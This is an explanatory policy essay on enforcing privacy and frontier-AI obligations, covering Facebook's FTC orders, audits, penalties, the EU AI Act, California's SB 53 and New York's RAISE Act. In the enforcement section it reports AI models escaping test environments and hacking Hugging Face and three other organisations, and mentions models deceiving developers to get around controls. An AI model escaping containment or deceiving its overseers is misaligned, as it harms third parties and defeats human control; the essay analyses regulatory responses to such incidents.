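Facebook provides a long test of supervision. In 2012 the FTC ended a case over the company's broken privacy promises with a twenty-year order that required it to keep a privacy programme and hire an outside assessor to report on it every two years. The FTC later accused Facebook of violating that order, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a stricter one. A federal court approved the settlement in April 2020.

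In May 2023 the FTC said the company, by then called Meta, had also failed to comply fully with the new order. It also accused Meta of misleading parents about whom their children could talk to in its Messenger Kids app, and of misrepresenting how much user data some app developers could see, according to Security Magazine. The agency proposed to ban Meta from profiting from data about under-18s.

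Meta denied that the FTC could do this, arguing among other things that the proceeding violated its right to a jury trial and that the proposed changes went far beyond modifying an order (Meta, 2024). FTC Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya voted to start the case but questioned whether the limits on children's data were closely enough related to the earlier violations, as Kelley Drye's *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from “Monetizing” Minors’ Data* notes. A judge refused to halt the proceeding. In April 2026 Meta was still trying to stop the case, which could bar it from using minors' data to target advertisements or train AI, according to Yuan and Swift (2026) in *US FTC fights Meta’s fresh attempt to stop reopening of $5bn privacy*.

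The 2012 order clearly did not prevent the Cambridge Analytica scandal. It is less certain that supervision failed a second time, because the 2023 accusations remain unproven and some of them, including most of the Messenger Kids complaint, concern conduct from before April 2020. Regulators also find more problems at companies they watch closely, and there is no similar unsupervised company to compare against.

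The two orders failed in different ways. Under the first, the assessor missed the problem. In 2017 the accounting firm PwC told the FTC that Facebook's privacy controls had worked effectively over the previous two years, although Facebook had learned during that time that Cambridge Analytica held its users' data. The second order required the assessor to do its own testing instead of relying mainly on what managers said, and allowed the FTC to approve or remove the assessor. This assessor did report weaknesses, which the FTC used in its 2023 case. But three years later the agency had still not been able to change the order, and better audits are of limited use if the company can spend years disputing the response to them.

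### Audits, certificates and penalties for disobedience

An order to a company that trains AI should specify what happens when an audit finds a problem. If Meta had agreed in 2020 to suspend certain uses of data after a bad report, the FTC might not have needed to reopen the order. Companies will resist such a term, and it should allow a quick appeal in case the auditor is wrong.

It would be better to require an audit before each large training run than a report every two years. A two-year cycle may suit a privacy programme, but a developer can train several models between reports, and an auditor who arrives after training has to rely on records that the developer chose to keep. Before training, the auditor could compare the list of datasets with the files the training software will read, and test whether the filters remove the data they should.

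The company normally pays its auditor, which has a conflict of interest if it wants to be hired again. An authority can reduce this conflict by choosing the auditor itself, limiting how long one firm can do the job, and publishing a summary of the audit. It should also repeat a few of the auditor's tests. The FTC has the powers to do this under many of its orders, but it can't use them often at every company it supervises.

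A certificate is cheaper because the company only has to state that it has obeyed. It is most useful when a named manager signs it and risks punishment for lying. The 2020 order against Facebook requires its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to certify compliance every quarter. This gives the company a reason to check before he signs, but it doesn't prove that the check was any good.

Penalties for breaching an order have to grow for as long as the company disobeys. France threatened Clearview with €100,000 for each day of delay, and the €5.2 million penalty equals 52 days of delay. The Dutch authority capped its additional penalties at €5.1 million, according to Fortune (2024). Once a company reaches such a cap, it owes nothing more under that order if it keeps disobeying. Clearview paid no one, so neither design made a difference in its case.

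A court can also supervise a company directly. In August 2026 a New Mexico court ordered five years of court-supervised changes to Facebook and Instagram in a separate case about children's safety, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice. A judge who already knows the case can react faster than an agency that has to start a new one. But judges have few technical staff, so they would depend on someone else to inspect a training pipeline.

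British regulators have responded to slow appeals by settling more cases. The law firm Slaughter and May finds it unsurprising that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has avoided appeals like Clearview's in recent cases by reaching agreements with companies. Like negotiated halts, these settlements give other companies no ruling to follow.

### Making managers liable

Personal liability would deter a manager who expects to leave before the company pays a fine, and it can work even when the company has no assets that authorities can seize.

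The Dutch authority has been investigating whether it can hold Clearview's directors responsible. According to Biometric Update, its chairman said they are liable if they know about a violation, can stop it, and deliberately don't. Clearview's directors would find it hard to say they didn't know after four authorities had published decisions. The chief executive at the time of the Dutch fine has since left that post, so an authority also has to record who was in charge when the breach happened.

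American regulators have mostly spared senior managers of large companies. The FTC's 2019 settlement with Facebook did not accuse Zuckerberg personally, and two of the five commissioners voted against it, partly for that reason. But after a data breach at Drizly, an alcohol delivery service, the agency issued a 2023 order that bound the chief executive as well as the company. It required him to set up a security programme at certain businesses he might run in future. This seems a good model for orders against AI developers, whose founders often move on to new companies.

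There are good arguments against extending managers' personal liability much further. A manager who fears prison may avoid asking questions, because liability often depends on what they knew. Companies could shift the blame to junior staff or cover managers' costs through insurance and higher pay. Prosecutors would have to prove a deliberate breach in an area where lawyers still disagree about what is lawful. Personal liability is therefore easiest to justify when a manager breaks a clear order or signs a false certificate, because they can't claim that the rule was uncertain.

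### Moving out of reach

Companies can weaken enforcement by changing where they are established. A move to Ireland gives a company a different regulator, and the Italian fine against OpenAI was overturned because of its Irish subsidiary, without anyone deciding whether the training was lawful. PimEyes, another face-search service, began in Poland and now appears to be registered in Belize, according to Solomon. That move may leave it with no regulator able to collect a fine.

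Lawmakers could let the authority that opened a case finish it even if the company sets up elsewhere during the investigation. This would remove the reward for moving late, but enforcement would be less consistent because two authorities might be dealing with the same company at once. For companies outside the EU, authorities could focus more on the duty to appoint a representative. Failing to appoint one is itself a breach of the GDPR, and the Dutch authority counted it against Clearview. This breach is also easy to prove, so an authority could act on it long before it has finished examining the training data.

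### Changing the law: Illinois and the Digital Omnibus

A company facing large penalties can also try to change the rules. Illinois limited damages under its biometric privacy law in 2024, after businesses complained about ruinous claims. Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal appeals court applied the limit to cases that were already pending when the amendment passed. Companies that had already broken the law therefore face much smaller claims. A developer that expects similar help will discount a penalty, just as it does for the chance of a successful appeal.

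The amendment may still have been justified. White Castle had a reasonable complaint about its possible $17 billion liability, and the Illinois Supreme Court had suggested that lawmakers look at the problem. But excessive penalties gave companies their best argument for weakening the law, which is another reason to avoid stacking them.

In Europe the main change under discussion is the Digital Omnibus, which the European Commission presented in November 2025. A year later it was still a proposal, and it can't become law until the European Parliament and national governments agree on a text. The Commission proposed to confirm that developers can rely on legitimate interests to train AI, and to let them keep small amounts of sensitive data, such as health information, that remain in a dataset despite efforts to remove them. It also proposed narrowing the definition of personal data, so that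 a record might count as personal for a company that can identify the person but not for one that can't.

Supporters say the current rules are more uncertain than strict. The EDPB already accepts that legitimate interests can justify training, but each authority applies the test itself, and a small developer can't afford a court case to find out whether it passes. Scraping the web without collecting some sensitive data is also practically impossible, so a strict reading would make almost every large language model unlawful, including those from careful companies. The Commission expects the whole package to save businesses and public bodies at least €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. Supporters add that the uncertainty hurts European developers most, since the largest American companies can pay for years of litigation.

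noyb and other privacy groups see the package as a reward for companies that trained first and asked later. The EU's data protection authorities support some of the simplification but urged lawmakers in February 2026 not to change the definition of personal data. This objection seems the stronger one. Confirming a legal basis still leaves the developer with a balancing test and people with a right to object. A narrower definition could take some datasets outside the law altogether, and no fine, injunction or collective action under the GDPR could then reach them.

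If the final text tells developers which safeguards they need, authorities could check for those safeguards, just as they can check a cookie banner for a reject button, instead of arguing about whether training is lawful at all. Until lawmakers decide, an authority with a pending case would do well to focus on conduct that would probably be unlawful under either version, such as training on private messages without telling the people who wrote them.

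## Applying the same instruments to frontier AI obligations

Lawmakers have also given developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, duties that go beyond data handling. These developers must publish safety plans, assess their models for dangerous abilities and report serious incidents. Enforcers rely mainly on fines, as they do in privacy law. But a company can break these rules without hurting anyone, and outsiders may never notice.

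### The duties in December 2026

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk", broadly the most powerful ones, must also test them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against attackers, as Nemko Digital sets out.

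California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit "catastrophic risk", the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage.

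| Rules | Main duties | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Training summary, copyright policy and documentation; for systemic-risk models, also testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports | European Commission, through its AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Duties in August 2025, enforcement on 2 August 2026 |
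| California, SB 53 | Safety framework, a report on each new model, incident reports within 15 days | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same, but incident reports within 72 hours | State attorney general, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027 |
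| White House accord | Internal safety teams and outside auditors | Nobody, because it is voluntary | None | Signed 29 September 2026, first deadline 31 December |

Amendments in 2026 changed several of these entries. The EU's AI Omnibus, which became law in the summer, postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. It did not postpone enforcement against general-purpose models. It also put the AI Office in sole charge of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. (The proposed changes to the GDPR are in a separate bill.)

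New York weakened its RAISE Act before the law took effect. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the state cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. Illinois passed a similar law in mid-2026, the first to require third-party audits, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*. The federal government may still try to override some of these state laws.

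Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have joined the next stage of the White House accord. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that they agreed to form safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before those standards are final. If a company falsely told customers that it had passed an audit, the FTC might treat that as deception, but it couldn't punish the company just for leaving the accord.

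### What enforcers have done so far

Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers. More than 30 companies received one, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). A request can lead to a formal investigation but is not an accusation of a breach.

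OpenAI and Anthropic received more pointed questions in October. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The AI Office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

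Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' replies, and it has not fined anyone under these rules.

Any case would face an early legal obstacle because the AI Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. Stanciuc's article cites people familiar with the matter who think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute this broad a reading of the Act. If they are right, the Act does not cover the testing in which these models caused damage.

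American state law has a similar gap. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* might not have covered it either. Under that act, a developer must report a loss of control if it kills or injures someone, and a cyberattack by a model if the harm reaches the threshold for a catastrophe. The developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

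A developer whose model hacks another company could therefore conclude in good faith that it has nothing to report. That possibility matters more than whether the deadline is 72 hours or 15 days. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53 (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), says that California will need to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

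### Which duties resemble data protection?

The training summary and the copyright policy are the duties closest to privacy law. The Commission's template for the summary asks developers to list the largest sources they scraped, including the top 10% of web domains by amount of content. This gives outsiders a more regular public record of training data than they have ever had. A newspaper can check whether its site is listed, and researchers can compare summaries across models.

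The European Commission (2026) told the European Parliament that the copyright policy must explain how the developer finds and respects rights holders' opt-outs. Publishers can test part of this by watching which crawlers visit their sites. The AI Office checks whether a policy exists and meets the requirements, but it doesn't decide whether the developer copied each work lawfully, so authors still have to sue over that.

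Safety frameworks and model reports are harder to judge. Anyone can see when one is missing, but even a long one may contain little information. New York can penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework, which gives the developer a reason to promise as little as the law allows. The FTC's deception cases create the same incentive. Developers can also black out trade secrets and security details, although they must keep the full version for five years.

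The remaining duties concern rare and severe harm, and the methods that worked for cookie banners fail here. Suppose one developer's precautions leave a 1% chance of disaster each year and another's leave a 5% chance. The first has a 90% chance of avoiding disaster for ten years, and the second has a 60% chance. Ten years without a disaster would therefore be weak evidence of which company had been careful. Regulators have to look at near misses, test results and whether staff follow the company's procedures, and the company holds most of that evidence.

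### Maximum penalties and Meta's revenue

Meta's revenue in 2025 was about $201 billion. The table shows how the highest possible penalties compare with that.

| Law | Highest penalty for Meta | Share of 2025 revenue | Time Meta takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 0.0005% | Under 3 minutes |
| RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | 0.0015% | 8 minutes |
| EU AI Act | About $6 billion | 3% | 11 days |
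| GDPR, for comparison | About $8 billion | 4% | 15 days |

Meta would have earned even New York's original maximum of $30 million in less than 80 minutes. For a developer just above the $500 million threshold, $1 million is about 17 hours of revenue. The state penalties could add up if a court counted many violations, as the New Mexico judge did in Meta's privacy case. But a missing framework is one document, so a court might count it as one violation. No court has decided how to count violations of these laws.

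If the chance of enforcement is 20%, the expected penalty for a single SB 53 violation is at most $200,000, which is too little to influence a decision about launching a major model.

Supporters of the state laws don't rely mainly on fines. Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to gather evidence about AI risks so that lawmakers can write better rules later. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. These are reasonable arguments for making companies publish routine documents, which cost little and that business customers may ask for anyway. They are less convincing for incident reports, because the more damaging an incident is, the more reason a company has to hide it.

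Suppose that disclosing an incident would cost Meta $50 million in lost business. If the penalty for hiding it is $1 million, hiding it is cheaper even if discovery is certain. If the penalty is $6 billion, hiding it is cheaper only if the chance of having to pay is below about 0.8%. The EU's maximum is therefore high enough to make disclosure cheaper, but only if the Commission is willing to impose something close to it for concealment alone.

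### A missing report and a concealed incident

Each enforcement instrument depends on some combination of four conditions.

| Condition | Instruments that need it most | When a public safety report is missing | When a developer conceals an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| An identifiable victim | Damages suits and collective claims for money | Fails, because nobody has suffered a loss | May hold, but the victim may not know which developer to sue |
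| Visible conduct | All of them | Holds | Fails until an insider talks or someone traces the harm |
| A company able to pay | Fines and damages | Holds for the largest developers | Holds for a small incident but may fail after a disaster |
| An authority or court able to act in time | Stop orders and injunctions | Usually holds | Fails, because nobody knows to ask |

A missing report is a good case for a fine that grows every day until the company publishes it, because the breach is easy to prove and fix, like a missing reject button. A regulator could also keep the model off the market until the report appears. A damages suit would achieve nothing, and ordering the company to delete the model would be disproportionate unless the model itself were dangerous.

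The size of the penalty for a concealed incident matters less than how anyone would find out about it. According to Yicai (2026), a Chinese business news outlet, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI hack from a company blog post. The first investigations may concern two companies that described their incidents publicly. If the Commission punishes them as heavily as it would punish a cover-up, other developers will learn not to disclose their own incidents. The Commission could avoid this by reserving its largest fines for concealment and giving substantial credit for prompt disclosure.

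Deleting a model can help the company hide what happened, because investigators may need the model to find out why it misbehaved. They should secure a copy before anyone deletes it.

### The Commission's stronger procedure

The Commission has some advantages over the privacy authorities. It alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models, so a developer can't escape a case the way OpenAI did in Italy, by setting up in another EU country. Also, an appeal to the EU's courts doesn't automatically suspend a fine, although a judge can suspend it and companies often provide a bank guarantee instead of paying at once.

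The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand a model's source code, its parameters and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging, so that the company can't see which tests the investigators run. The developer gets at least 21 days to reply to any preliminary findings.

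In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and a preliminary finding that the developer broke the rules. A Commission spokesman said in September that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

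These powers resemble the temporary stop orders that changed companies' conduct fastest in privacy cases. But a ban on selling a model does not affect models that a company uses only internally, and the summer's hacks happened during testing.

The Commission also has few staff for this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its model-evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, and Agence Europe reports that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation that at least 160 staff supervise general-purpose models by 2030. New York will charge large developers for its office's running costs, which protects the office from budget cuts better than general taxation would.

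### Where private parties can act

The RAISE Act gives private parties no right to sue over violations, and only California's attorney general can seek SB 53's civil penalties. In Europe, anyone can send the AI Office a complaint. Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain through a separate channel, and the Commission must hear their views before closing a case they started.

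Approved organisations can also bring representative actions over breaches of the AI Act that harm or may harm consumers. A missing training summary could be a suitable target, since an injunction doesn't require proof of loss. It would be harder to show that a missing systemic-risk assessment threatens consumers as a group, and no such case was known by early December 2026.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. Someone injured by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The directive also covers medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal files. If the developer is outside the EU, the victim can often sue its importer or authorised representative instead.

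Two of the directive's rules of evidence could help claimants when a company is secretive. A court can order the company to disclose relevant documents, and if the company refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Whether the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models count as such requirements is untested.

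The directive is less useful for the breaches that enforcers have dealt with so far. It gives no compensation for an invasion of privacy alone, and only people, not companies, can claim, so Hugging Face couldn't have used it. It also applies only after someone has been harmed, so a developer owes nothing under it merely for never publishing a safety report.

### The suit to block frontier development

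On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' leaders, who have warned that AI could threaten humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

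The plaintiffs don't have to uncover hidden conduct, because the companies openly say that they are building more powerful models. An injunction, unlike damages, would also come before the harm. But under California's main unfair-competition statute, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property, and a future danger to everyone is hard to show as such a loss. A nonprofit may be able to count the resources it spent responding to the practice as its loss.

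The request is also far broader than any order that stopped a use of data, because it would halt five companies' most important work. The companies will presumably argue that lawmakers should make such a decision. If the suit reaches discovery, it could produce internal documents about risk even if it later fails.

### Rival proposals

People who find the present rules inadequate disagree about what to add. Each main proposal has some support in the record of privacy enforcement but depends on an unproven assumption.

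| Proposal | What it takes from the privacy record | What it assumes without evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing or prior approval | Authorities have the most influence before training or launch | A regulator can recognise a dangerous model in advance |
| Outside audits | A company's own assurances are weak evidence | Auditors can measure rare risks, and someone will act on a bad report |
| Court-ordered blocks | Halts can harm users and companies that did nothing wrong | The government will discover an imminent catastrophe in time to prove it |
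| Liability with compulsory insurance | Legal risk can influence a developer's choice of data, but a company may be unable to pay | Insurers can price a disaster that has never happened |
| Whistleblower protection | Outsiders rarely see what happens during training | Staff will recognise a breach and trust the authority enough to report it |

Licensing would change who suffers from delay. A company appealing a GDPR fine can keep earning money for years, but a developer waiting for a licence can't launch, so it has a strong reason to cooperate and hand over evidence. However, a small, cautious licensing office could hold back useful models, and only the richest companies might be able to afford the wait. Requiring a licence only to sell a model would not have prevented the summer's hacks. To do that, the licence would have to cover training or testing, which would mean inspecting companies'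 research.

Audits are the mildest addition, and Illinois already requires them. Facebook's record suggests that audits need a consequence, such as delaying the next training run or release until the company fixes a serious problem. Neither the White House accord nor any known privacy order includes such a term.

Anthropic's draft federal bill, which Politico published on 16 October 2026, would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence. The bill would override some state laws, but Anthropic called the wording of that provision "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

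There is a serious case for this approach because a judge would test the government's evidence before millions of people lost a service, and officials couldn't easily use the power to punish a company for political reasons. Its weakness is that the catastrophe must be "imminent". By the time the government can prove that, it may be too late to prevent the catastrophe, particularly if the developer holds most of the evidence. Italy's regulator stopped ChatGPT on provisional findings, and the EU's interim measures for AI models also require only a preliminary finding and an urgent risk. A compromise would allow a short block on weaker evidence, followed quickly by a full hearing.

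In *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, Mills (2026) reports that another bill, from US senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner, would create an AI Safety Board and allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. One violation lasting a year would cost up to about $91 million, which Meta earns in four hours. That is still low for the largest companies, but unlike the fixed maximums in California and New York, a daily penalty increases the longer a company covers up a violation.

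Supporters of liability, following Shavell's argument about who knows the risks best, want developers to choose the precautions and pay for the harm. Compulsory insurance would help victims when a developer can't afford to compensate them, and insurers might refuse to cover careless companies. California left liability provisions out of SB 53 after industry lobbying, according to *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025).

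The harm SB 53 is meant to prevent may be too large for ordinary insurance. American nuclear power offers a precedent. Plant operators must carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund, but the law limits what they owe after an accident. A similar limit for AI would leave part of the worst risk with the public. Insurers also price nuclear and other risks using engineering standards that AI mostly lacks. Liability backed by insurance therefore seems better suited to frequent, moderate harm, such as hacks by AI agents, than to a catastrophe.

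Whistleblowers could help expose concealed incidents, which every other proposal handles poorly. The AI Office has launched a confidential reporting tool, according to Mätzler. SB 53 protects some employees from retaliation, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The law mainly protects staff whose job is to manage the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer on another team who discovers a cover-up may not qualify. New York lets any member of the public report an incident, but the RAISE Act has no whistleblower protection of its own.

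Better detection raises the expected penalty much more where the maximum penalty is large. If whistleblowers raised the chance of punishment from 20% to 40%, Meta's maximum expected penalty for one violation would rise by $200,000 in California and by about $1.2 billion under the AI Act. California would need to protect more employees and raise its maximum penalty before an insider's report would be a serious financial threat.
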